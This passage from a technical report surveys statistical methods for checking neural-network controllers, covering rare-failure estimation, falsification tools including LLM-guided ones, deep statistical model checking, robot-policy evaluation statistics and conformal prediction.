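A simulation has to stop, so the monitor must be able to determine from a finite trace whether the requirement holds. Zuliani and colleagues prove that this is always possible if every temporal operator in the requirement has a time limit. The simulation never has to run longer than the largest sum of nested limits. For example, □[0,100] ◇[0,5] φ, which requires φ to hold at or within 5 seconds after every moment in the first 100 seconds, needs a simulation of up to 105 seconds, while the cruise requirement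 needs 5 seconds.

If the gap had to stay large enough forever, a finite trace could refute the requirement but never confirm it, since a violation might follow after the simulation ends. The reverse holds for a requirement that something must eventually happen, which a finite trace can confirm but never refute. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible, and 0 otherwise. However many tails come up in a row, heads might still have a tiny probability, so the data cannot distinguish the two cases.

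SMC therefore needs additional knowledge about the model, such as which transitions can occur or a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. Many finite models end in a state that they cannot leave, and the simulation can stop there. General limits on how long to simulate tend to be impractical. For a model with five states and no transition probability below 0.05, one calculation by Budde and colleagues requires runs of more than 500 million steps to estimate an expected reward with an additional error of at most 1.

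A plant with continuous variables and continuous noise usually has no smallest transition probability. Simulations that run for 5 seconds without a violation are no evidence about the sixth second unless a separate argument, such as an invariant or a supermartingale certificate, covers the time after the simulation ends.

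## Rare failures and the search for counterexamples

The rarer a failure is, the more simulations it takes to estimate its probability. If a run fails with probability p, then after n runs the standard error of the observed failure rate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. The fuel-controller simulations in the previous section took more than two seconds each. At that pace, 100 million runs would take seven years.

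### Aviation's target

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a far stricter target for airliners. Its current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. It requires that no single failure be catastrophic and that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, divided among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

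The zero-failure rule from the previous section requires about three billion clean runs to show such a rate with 95 percent confidence. If each run covers an hour, that is more than 340,000 years of flying. But the target is set per hour, so fewer runs are needed if each one covers an event that happens less than once an hour. If an aircraft needs its collision-avoidance system once every 1,000 hours, the system can fail in one of every million encounters and still meet the target, which takes only three million clean runs to show.

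The FAA considers numerical analysis generally insufficient on its own, because the assumptions and data behind it are uncertain. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as a way to limit design errors. A badly trained network would presumably count as a design error, so even a very low simulated failure rate would be only part of the evidence.

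### Importance sampling

Statistical model checkers have adopted several techniques for rare events, as Ray and Thakkar note. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Let f be the real probability density of the random inputs, and g the density that the engineer samples from instead. Each run x gets the weight

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

The estimate of the failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. If g makes a failure a thousand times more likely, each occurrence has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average as long as g can produce every failure that f can.

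Suppose the cruise controller's distance sensor has an error that stays constant during each trip. Let z be the amount by which the sensor overstates the gap, measured in standard deviations. It is normally distributed around 0, and the car gets too close if z exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. The engineer instead draws z from a normal distribution centred at 4.75, so half of the runs fail. Each run has a weight of e^(11.28 − 4.75z), which is about 0.000013 for a run exactly at the limit. About 540 runs give a relative error of 10 percent.

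The ideal g would be the real distribution restricted to failing runs. Every weight would then equal the failure probability itself, and a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing this g requires knowing that answer. The cross-entropy method searches a simple family, such as normal distributions, for the member closest to the ideal. Cross-entropy is the measure of closeness. With normal distributions of fixed width, the method works like this:

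1. Draw runs from the current distribution, starting with the real one.
2. Keep the 10 percent of runs with the smallest safety margins. If more than 10 percent fail, keep all the failures instead.
3. Move the centre of the distribution to the average of the kept runs, weighted by f/g.
4. Repeat until enough runs fail, then estimate the probability from fresh runs.

In the example, with many runs per round, the centre moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95.

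A poor choice of g can miss a failure mode completely. Suppose the network also speeds up dangerously when the sensor understates the gap by more than 4.5 standard deviations, because its training data contained no such readings. This raises the true failure probability to 4.4 in a million. Smaller understatements only make the car brake earlier, which increases the margin, so the cross-entropy method moves g away from the second failure mode. With g centred at 4.75, an error below −4.5 comes up about once in 10²⁰ runs. The engineer gets an estimate of one in a million with a small standard error, even though this is less than a quarter of the true probability.

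Further runs from the same g will not reveal the mistake. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because that one run in 10²⁰ would have a weight above 10¹⁴. A common precaution is to draw some runs, say every tenth, from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, but the second failure mode still appears only about once in three million runs. An engineer who already knows about both modes can give g a separate peak for each.

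Importance sampling also becomes less reliable when randomness enters at every control step, because the weight is then a product with one factor per step. If g shifts a normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at each of 50 steps, the weights average 1 but their squares average about 270,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. The exact binomial interval does not apply to weighted runs, and the usual confidence intervals for them are approximations that become exact only as the number of runs grows.

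### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the distributions unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. For the cruise controller, the stages could be decreasing values of the safety margin, from about 26 metres at the start to zero. With six levels and 1,000 runs per stage, the procedure is:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or the 5 seconds are over.
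2. Save the complete state of every run that reached the level, including the time and the current command.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and stop them at the second level or when time runs out.
4. Continue to the last level, then multiply the six success rates.

If each of six stages succeeds with probability 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, each stage adds 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.054, so the relative error is about 23 percent. Plain simulation would need about 18 million runs for the same precision, whereas splitting uses 6,000 partial runs.

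This calculation is for the ideal case, in which the stages are independent and every saved state at a level is equally likely to lead to the next level. In practice, some states are more likely to do so than others, and many later runs descend from a few early ones, so the error is larger. Splitting also requires randomness during the run. In the cruise benchmark, only the starting state varies, so every copy of a saved state would continue in the same way.

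Splitting works only if the levels measure progress towards failure. Automatic methods usually count how many discrete events separate the current state from a failure. This count can be uninformative when a failure depends on timing. In the introductory example of *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025), a system loses power only if the grid fails while somebody is replacing the backup battery. The battery needs replacing every 9.8 to 12 time units and the replacement takes at most 0.1, so whether a failure is close depends on the time remaining on each component's clock. The paper's method works backwards from the failure to calculate which combinations of clock values can lead to it, and uses the number of remaining events as the level.

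They tested the method on a synthetic system whose four components must fail in a particular order, not on a neural controller. From 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours, they estimated the failure probability at 5.24 × 10⁻⁷. The methods then had 30 minutes each:

| Method | Estimate (× 10⁻⁷) | 
|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary splitting | 7.1 ± 7.0 |
| Time-sensitive, 10 events back | 4.3 ± 1.4 |
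| Time-sensitive, 22 events back | 11 ± 4.6 |

The plain simulation estimate is based on a single failure in 5.4 million runs. The last interval does not contain the reference value. The failure takes only ten events, so looking further back creates irrelevant levels that use up simulation time. In a second test with 50,000 runs per method, plain simulation and ordinary splitting produced no failures, while all five time-sensitive variants gave intervals that contained the reference value.

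### Measuring how close a trace comes to failing

Both techniques work better if the engineer knows roughly where the failures are. Falsification searches for them directly, guided by the robustness of an STL requirement, which is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement and negative if the trace violates it. A few rules define this number:

- For an elementary statement h ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of h.
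- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For the cruise requirement, the robustness is the smallest safety margin in the run.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car with automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spaced evenly over 50 seconds and interpolated. With full throttle at the first three points, no throttle afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness (the margin below the limit) is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the speed peaks at 120.2 and the robustness is −0.2, which makes this input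 a counterexample.

An optimizer treats the ten numbers as variables and the robustness as the quantity to minimise. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common choice, simulated annealing. It starts with a random input, changes it slightly and simulates again. If the robustness falls, it keeps the change. If the robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), so that the search can escape local minima. The "temperature" T decreases over time. A change that raises the robustness by 0.5 is kept with probability 0.61 at T = 1, but with probability below 0.01 at T = 0.1. The search stops as soon as the robustness is negative. Starting from the near miss above, for example, the search could raise the throttle value at 25 seconds, which also raises the interpolated throttle just before 20 seconds and so increases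 the speed.

The robustness can also mislead the search. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak car speed. If the engine peaks at 3,400, the robustness is 400 whether the car reaches 30 or 40, so the optimizer gets no information about the car's speed. The tool ForeSee avoids this by choosing which parts of the formula to measure and treating the others as true or false. Requirements about gears cause a different problem, because the gear is a whole number and small changes to the input often leave the robustness unchanged.

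### Competition results on neural controllers

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP gives each tool ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations each. The organisers then check the reported inputs independently. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight tools, two of them new. GLLMPro uses a language model to generate inputs, and CRLFal trains an agent by reinforcement learning to produce them. On the speed requirement above, CRLFal succeeded in all ten attempts with 31 simulations on average, though it used only step-shaped inputs. ForeSee succeeded in eight attempts with 473 simulations on average, and random search never succeeded.

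Two of the models have neural controllers. In one, a network moves a levitating magnet to a position that the input specifies, and the magnet must settle close to that position after each change. In the other, a recurrent network regulates a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay within a narrow range. The table shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

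| Requirement | Random search | FReaK (2025) | LLM-Falsifier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, tolerance of about 3% | 10 (39) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
| Magnet, tolerance of about 4% | 0 | 10 (31) | 0 |
| Magnet, response in the first 3 seconds | 0 | 10 (192) | 10 (1) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

Loosening the magnet's tolerance by one percentage point made an easy problem so hard that random search never solved it. In 2026, ForeSee found a violation at the looser tolerance in nine of ten attempts, using 326 simulations on average.

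FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, learns an approximate linear model from the simulations so far. It computes the model's reachable sets, picks the input that should give the lowest robustness, and tries that input on the real system.

LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, gives a language model the requirement, the signal names and the results of recent simulations, including the moment that determined the robustness. Although limited to 100 simulations per attempt, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition tools. A small model needed an average of 25 simulations to break the speed limit when given unlabelled numbers, but only 1.4 when the prompt included the requirement and words such as "throttle" and "brake".

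That advantage largely disappeared on the neural benchmarks, where the input names give little indication of how to cause a failure. At the 3 percent tolerance, LLM-Falsifier did worse than random search. It violated the third magnet requirement on its first attempt, but a small model did so even with unlabelled numbers, so understanding the requirement cannot explain this. Perhaps language models tend to propose regular inputs, such as constant ones, which random sampling rarely produces. The strongest model also took 82 seconds per iteration on the transmission benchmark, so the method makes most sense when each simulation takes a long time to run.

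Other recent methods also try to reduce the number of simulations by learning a substitute for some or all of the system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) presents FalConN, which fits a neural network to the differential equations of the whole closed loop and converts the network into explicit formulas. An optimal-control solver then calculates an input that should violate the requirement. If the real system does not fail on that input, FalConN adds the new trace to its data and fits the model again. On the competition's 2024 benchmarks, which include the levitating magnet, it needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimizers without a model of the dynamics.

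Synthify, a tool by Shi and colleagues, replaces only the neural controller, with a short program of one or a few linear controllers that runs much faster. When a requirement has several parts, Synthify usually targets the most promising part but sometimes picks one at random to avoid repeatedly finding the same kind of violation. On eight systems with neural controllers, its success rate was 83.5 percent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, and the violations it found covered more than twice as many parts of the requirements.

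### What a failed search is worth

A failed search does not bound the failure probability. The zero-failure rule applies to independent runs from a fixed distribution, but an optimizer chooses each input based on earlier results. After 1,500 simulations without a failure, the system may still fail often in normal use. A failed search also does not show that no counterexample exists, since another tool may find one. In the 2024 competition, for example, FReaK could not falsify the requirement for an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, although a tool called DTFal could, according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). In 2025, FReaK falsified the same requirement with a single simulation.

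Random search bounds the probability of a violation, but only under the distribution it samples from. At the looser tolerance, its ten attempts on the magnet tested 15,000 random inputs in total and found no violation. With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 0.02 percent of inputs drawn this way violate the requirement, yet FReaK and ForeSee found inputs that do.

Some tools combine the search with a method that can rule out failures. Part-X, an option in the Python version of S-TaLiRo, divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of the robustness in each. It can give probabilistic guarantees about where violations lie, but these depend on how well the statistical model fits. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) computes bounds on the robustness for whole groups of runs, discards the groups these bounds show to be safe, and searches only the rest. This made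 the search up to 98 percent faster. In its tests, however, the controllers were ordinary programs, and a neural network modelled the plant. The discarded groups are guaranteed to be safe only if the assumed limit on that network's error is correct.

Engineers can use falsification to find faults to repair rather than to estimate a failure rate. Kötz and colleagues point out that a counterexample can help engineers correct the violation it reveals. It contains the exact inputs, so they can replay the failure, see when it begins and check whether a change prevents it. If the controller is a neural network, they can add the failing situation to its training data. They can also centre an importance-sampling distribution on that situation, so that the estimated failure rate includes a failure mode they would otherwise have missed.

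Ray and Thakkar note that a repaired component may still need evidence of how often it fails, and that a supplier's component may be difficult to change without reopening its certification. In that case, the failure rate may determine whether a repair is necessary.

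## Statistical model checking of neural controllers

Statistical model checking needs only a neural network's outputs. A larger network makes each simulated step slower but does not increase the number of runs needed, so the method works for networks far larger than those in the reachability competition.

In an early demonstration, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a simulated two-legged robot. Its controller has two layers of 400 neurons, too many for reachability tools of the time such as Verisig. Within 5 seconds, the robot had to walk a given distance without falling, drifting sideways, or tilting or turning by more than 45 degrees. They drew the initial positions and speeds of its feet from normal distributions and tested the probability of success against several thresholds. It came out between 0.88 and 0.98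 for a distance of 2.4, and between 0.80 and 0.88 for a distance of 3.0. No test needed more than about 160 runs on average. (The paper's table labels the thresholds inconsistently, but under any other reading the results contradict each other.)

Zarei and colleagues' algorithm computes the Clopper–Pearson error probability after each batch of runs and stops once it is below the permitted limit. This removes the need for an indifference region, but the repeated checks can raise the actual error probability above the limit. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, the permitted error is 5 percent, and the true probability is barely above 0.9. If the algorithm checks after every run, it stops with the wrong answer after two failures in the first three runs or three in the first eight. The probability of a wrong answer within eight runs is already 5.4 percent, and it keeps rising with further runs. The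 paper's theorem, which bounds the error probability at 5 percent, therefore fails close to the threshold. This probably mattered little in the experiments. Each test was repeated 100 times, and at least 98 repetitions agreed in every test of the robot.

### What the guarantee covers

In an earlier section, 2,995 runs of the cruise controller without a violation showed with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of runs violate the requirement. This result applies only to the network with those fixed weights, the simulator used, and the distribution of starting states and disturbances from which the runs were sampled.

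The distribution of starting states matters most when nothing else is random. Zarei and colleagues also studied a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain speed by rocking back and forth. Its probability of reaching the top was below 0.3 within 4 seconds, between 0.3 and 0.6 within 7 seconds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 within 10 seconds. The paper's text gives a value above 0.9 for 10 seconds, which contradicts its table. The car's equations contain no randomness once it has started, so the probability is the share of starting states from which the network succeeds, weighted by the distribution the researchers chose.

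Retraining changes the weights, which voids the guarantee even if the new network has the same architecture and performs better on average. Repeated retraining and testing can also produce a false guarantee. Suppose a developer keeps retraining the cruise controller until a version completes 2,995 clean runs, and that every version violates the requirement in exactly 0.1 percent of runs. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent. The developer would then claim with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1 percent, which is false.

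The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 versions, each test is allowed an error probability of 0.25 percent, which requires 5,989 clean runs instead of 2,995. The runs must also be new for every version. If the developer adds failing starting states to the training data and then tests on the same states, a clean result may only mean that the network has learned those cases.

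### Letting the network make the choices

Simulating a Markov decision process requires a way to choose an action in each state. If a trained network makes the choice, the result is a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next one, and a tool can sample its runs. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, call this approach deep statistical model checking. If the network picks an action that the current state does not allow, their tool moves the run to a "stalled" state, so the error counts against the network.

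The test case is Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid has to cross the finish line without hitting a wall. At every step, the network picks one of nine accelerations. With probability 0.2 the action fails and the car keeps its old velocity, as on a slippery road. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

Gros and colleagues estimated the probabilities separately for every cell of the map, with the car starting there at rest. Each estimate has a precision of ±0.01 at 95 percent confidence, so about one cell in 20 may be off by more than that. Plotting the estimates on the map shows where a network is unsafe. The probability of a crash was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track, but above 0.5 over sizeable areas of two larger tracks.

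The maps also revealed faults that did not show in the training statistics. On one track, 20,000 more training episodes slightly raised the average reward, but the probability of finishing fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line had learned a route around the bottom and never learned to drive the top half. Training from random points on the track fixed this.

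Because Racetrack is a finite model, an exhaustive model checker can compute the optimal strategy for comparison with the network. Gros and colleagues raised the failure probability of actions from 0.2 to 0.5, a level not used in training. Even the optimal strategy sometimes leads to a crash at that level, but the network matched its performance only near the finish line.

The scaling experiment divided each cell of a map into smaller ones until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly grew, but each run was longer, so the running time per cell rose in proportion to the size of the map. The number of runs depended more on how well the network drove. Poorly trained networks, which nearly always crash, and well-trained ones, which nearly always finish, needed only a few runs. Half-trained networks needed the most, since a probability near one half is the hardest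 to estimate. Calling the network took only 1 to 4 milliseconds.

### Choices that belong to the environment

The driver makes every nondeterministic choice in Racetrack, but in the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the pilot's responses remain nondeterministic because the networks do not determine them.

Many statistical model checkers silently pick among such options uniformly at random. Their results then apply only to a pilot who responds at random, not to all pilots. Suppose that exactly one of the 59,049 possible response sequences over ten seconds ends in a collision. A random pilot follows it on average once in 59,049 encounters, so there is a 95 percent chance that 2,995 simulated encounters would all end without a collision, even though a pilot who always followed that sequence would collide every time.

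A better approach is to sample strategies. A strategy is a rule that fixes the environment's choice in every state, and with a strategy in place the model is again a Markov chain. Storing a strategy as a table would take too much memory for a large model. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe a way to represent each one by a single 32-bit number:

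1. Draw a random number to identify the strategy.
2. Whenever a run reaches a state with k options, combine the identifier with the state and apply a hash function, which scrambles them into a new number.
3. Divide this number by k and use the remainder to select the option.

The same identifier always gives the same choice in the same state, so the tool can simulate many runs under one strategy without storing its choices. It then estimates the probability of failure for each sampled strategy and keeps the worst.

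Sampling strategies gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. If some sampled strategy causes failures with probability at least 0.02, the worst strategy does too. But no finite sample gives an upper bound, because it may not include the worst strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation for a method that uses no other information about the model.

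*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that the chance of sampling a bad strategy depends on how common such strategies are. If one strategy in 1,000 is close to the worst, a random sample of 2,995 strategies has a 95 percent chance of including one. If a failure requires one particular choice out of three in each of 20 states, only one strategy in 3.5 billion causes it. With 21 such states, there are more strategies than 32-bit identifiers.

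If the plant has continuous noise, a run almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a strategy sampled by hashing the state effectively makes a new random choice at every step. Rounding the state before hashing it avoids this, but restricts the search to strategies that take the same action in all states that round to the same value.

Comparing many strategies also calls for the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 strategies and a precision of ±0.01, Hoeffding's formula then requires about 53,000 runs per strategy instead of 18,445. Some algorithms therefore use a fixed number of runs and drop strategies early if they look harmless.

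### Predicting long drives from short ones

A self-driving system must handle many combinations of roads, and ordinary statistical model checking has to be repeated for each one. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed simulating short road segments separately and combining the results. The study used the MetaDrive driving simulator, its built-in neural driver, and four kinds of segment: a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout.

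One requirement, Tollgate, forbids the car from staying below a certain speed for more than three consecutive steps. A violation can begin at the end of one segment and finish in the next, so when the car leaves a segment, the method records how many consecutive slow steps it has just taken and evaluates the next segment starting from that count.

How the car enters a segment also depends on what came before, and the method corrects for this by importance sampling. Suppose that a quarter of the simulated intersection runs start fast and pass with probability 0.4, while the others start slowly and pass with probability 0.8, so the overall pass probability is 0.7. If half of all cars leave the preceding straight at high speed, the fast runs get a weight of 2 and the slow ones a weight of ⅔, which lowers the prediction to 0.6.

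With continuous speeds and headings, the weights are ratios of unknown probability densities. Pomalapally and colleagues estimate the densities by placing a small bell curve on every observed state and adding the curves up. The estimates approach the true densities as the number of runs grows, but there is no bound on their error after 1,000 runs, so the predictions come without a confidence level. The method also assumes that the driver reacts only to the current state.

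They recorded 1,000 traces per segment and predicted the results for seven routes under four requirements. For comparison, they simulated each complete route 1,000 times. The probabilities of meeting the Tollgate requirement were:

| Route | Complete simulation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Straight, intersection, straight | 0.652 | 0.690 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 0.431 | 0.474 |
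| Curve, straight, intersection, straight | 0.567 | 0.621 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Straight, then a curve, intersection or roundabout at random | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| Straight, then all three in random order | 0.915 | 0.894 |

The complete simulations are estimates too. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs give a precision of ±0.043 at 95 percent confidence, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. However, the difference exceeds 0.05 in eight of the 28 combinations of route and requirement. The largest difference, 0.116, occurs on the route with a random order, for a requirement that the car eventually steers sharply for three steps in a row. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the states in which cars leave one segment and the states in which simulations of the next segment start.

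The errors also tend to go in the dangerous direction. For the two safety requirements, the prediction was higher than the result of the complete simulation in nine of ten cases on the five fixed routes, and practically equal in the tenth.

The two random routes do not fit the rest of the table. If a car passes a straight and an intersection with probability 0.707, a random choice among three continuations gives at most 0.902, even if the other two never cause a violation, yet the prediction is 0.958. Those routes probably used different road layouts or settings.

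The method is most useful when a developer wants to check many routes quickly. With 15 minutes of simulation for each combination, it produced about 15 times as many traces as complete simulation, because segments are short and can run in parallel. Its estimates then differed by 0.029 on average from its own results in the first experiment, while those of complete simulation differed by 0.039 from its own earlier results. These differences do not include the systematic gaps described above. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single route, they were equally accurate, so the saving comes from using the same segment traces for several routes.

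### Large robot policies

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and output a robot's movements. Roboticists call any such controller a policy. These networks can have billions of weights, so statistics is the only method in this report that can be used to assess their overall behaviour. Test runs often take place on real robots, which removes the gap between simulator and reality but makes every run expensive. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot evaluations typically have only 10 to 60 trials.

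Such small samples support only weak claims. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of a model for humanoid robots, reports intervals for ten real runs per task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates what 20 or 50 trials can show:

| Trials | Result | What follows at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 successes | Success rate between 11 and 60 percent |
| 10 | no successes | Success rate at most 28 percent |
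| 20 | no failures | Failure rate at most 13.9 percent |
| 50 | no failures | Failure rate at most 5.8 percent |
| 50 | 38 successes | Success rate at least 64.1 percent |

The first two rows use the approximate Wilson interval.

Larger studies spread their trials over many policies and tasks. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora et al., 2026) compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real runs. Showing that a single policy fails in fewer than 0.1 percent of runs would take 2,995 real runs without a failure, more than the study's real runs for all 89 policies combined.

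The Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 real trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and normally 200 in simulation. They randomised the order of the policies, and the people running the trials did not know which policy was in control. Policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one did better overall than policies trained on that task alone.

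The study also shows how narrow such results are. After the trials, the team found a data-processing error in the training of its large models. The measured success rates still hold for the flawed networks, but corrected networks would need new trials. The team also notes that its intervals do not cover the randomness of training, so another network trained the same way could perform differently. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a fine-tuned policy did not move in 89 of 200 runs. The problem did not appear when the team changed the test conditions.

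Since these samples are too small to certify high reliability, most of the statistical work is about which of two policies is better. Even this comparison can take many trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 percent risk of missing a real one.

Snyder and colleagues reduce this number with a test that may stop after any trial. Both policies attempt the task, and each receives a score between 0 and 1. The test statistic starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

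1 + ξ (score of the new policy − score of the old policy)

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on earlier trials only. If ξ stays at 0.5, a success for the new policy and a failure for the old one multiply the statistic by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. If the new policy is no better, the statistic is a supermartingale and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, for instance after eight such wins in a row, the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better.

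Scoring partial progress makes the test faster because it distinguishes a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves. On five hardware tasks from the Toyota study, the original plan took 500 trials. Stopping early would have reduced this to 376 with the best test that used only success or failure, and to 286 with partial scores. One task remained undecided either way.

Ranking several policies requires many pairwise comparisons (21 for seven policies), so the Bonferroni correction would leave each one with a small share of the permitted error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) redistributes the share of each decided comparison to those still undecided, which reduced the number of trials by up to half.

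They applied AnyRank to RoboArena, a benchmark in which many evaluators test general-purpose policies in their own environments. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, AnyRank could not separate the top five at 90 percent confidence, although their average scores ranged from 0.403 to 0.459. The benchmark's own leaderboard method produced a complete ranking from the same trials, but it had ordered several of those five differently after 2,450 trials. In a comparison of four policies, the leaderboard method placed one called PG-Diff above π₀-FAST, whereas AnyRank's analysis of all the available data found π₀-FAST to be better.

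All these guarantees assume that trials are independent draws from one distribution. *Physical AI* warns that trials on the same set-up or with the same operator may be correlated. Adaptive testing breaks the assumption on purpose. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses each new test condition based on the information it is expected to provide, which typically saves 20 to 40 of 100 trials. The exact binomial interval does not apply to conditions chosen this way, so the estimate relies on the statistical model that guides the choice.

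Many runs on a few tasks also provide little information about other tasks. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) reports an evaluation with 8,400 runs on only 40 tasks. It computes confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks with replacement from the original 40 and recalculating the result from all the runs of the drawn tasks. The width of an interval therefore reflects how much results vary between tasks, and thousands more runs on the same tasks would not reduce that variation.

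The same limit applies to general-purpose language models, which can now control robots. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 42 tasks with 50 attempts each. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,100 independent attempts give the overall success rate on these tasks to within 3 percentage points. For a single task, 25 successes in 50 attempts would only place the success rate between 36 and 64 percent.

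## Conformal prediction and the scenario approach

Statistical model checking estimates how often a system meets a requirement that the engineer fixed in advance. Conformal prediction and the scenario approach use the same kind of independent runs to construct a region that a new run will probably stay in, or a design that will probably work in a new situation. Conformal prediction starts from a prediction and calculates how wide a margin to put around it. The scenario approach fits a set or a controller to sampled cases and bounds the probability that a new case will fall outside the set or make the controller fail.

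### A tube around a prediction

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to predict, from the cars' starting positions and speeds, the cruise controller's gap at each of the 50 control steps. Such a fast stand-in for the full simulation is a surrogate, and its training gives no bound on its errors. Split conformal prediction, the version that Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, use in their survey, supplies a bound in four steps:

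1. Hold back n simulated runs that play no part in the training.
2. Give each run a score, here the largest difference between the predicted and the actual gap at any of the 50 steps.
3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted probability of a miss.
4. Put a tube of that half-width around the prediction for a new run.

With 99 runs and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8 metres, the gap in a new run stays within 0.8 metres of its prediction at all 50 steps with probability at least 90 percent. This holds because the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the run stays inside the tube if its score ranks among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't depend on the surrogate's quality, so a poor surrogate also has a valid tube, but a wide one.

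Scoring each run by its largest error keeps the required number of runs small. If the engineer calibrated each step separately, the 50 miss probabilities could add up, so each would have to be at most 0.002. That would require at least 499 runs, because with fewer, the rank would exceed the number of runs.

The counting argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent runs from one distribution are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the engineer tunes the surrogate on the held-back runs, retrains the controller after calibration, or picks the calibration runs with a falsification tool.

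The 90 percent guarantee is also an average over starting states. If 8 percent of runs start with an unusually short gap, the tube could miss all of them and still contain 90 percent of all runs. Lindemann and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee the same probability for each input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Dividing each error by an estimate of the typical error for that starting state partly addresses this by widening the tube where the surrogate is less reliable.

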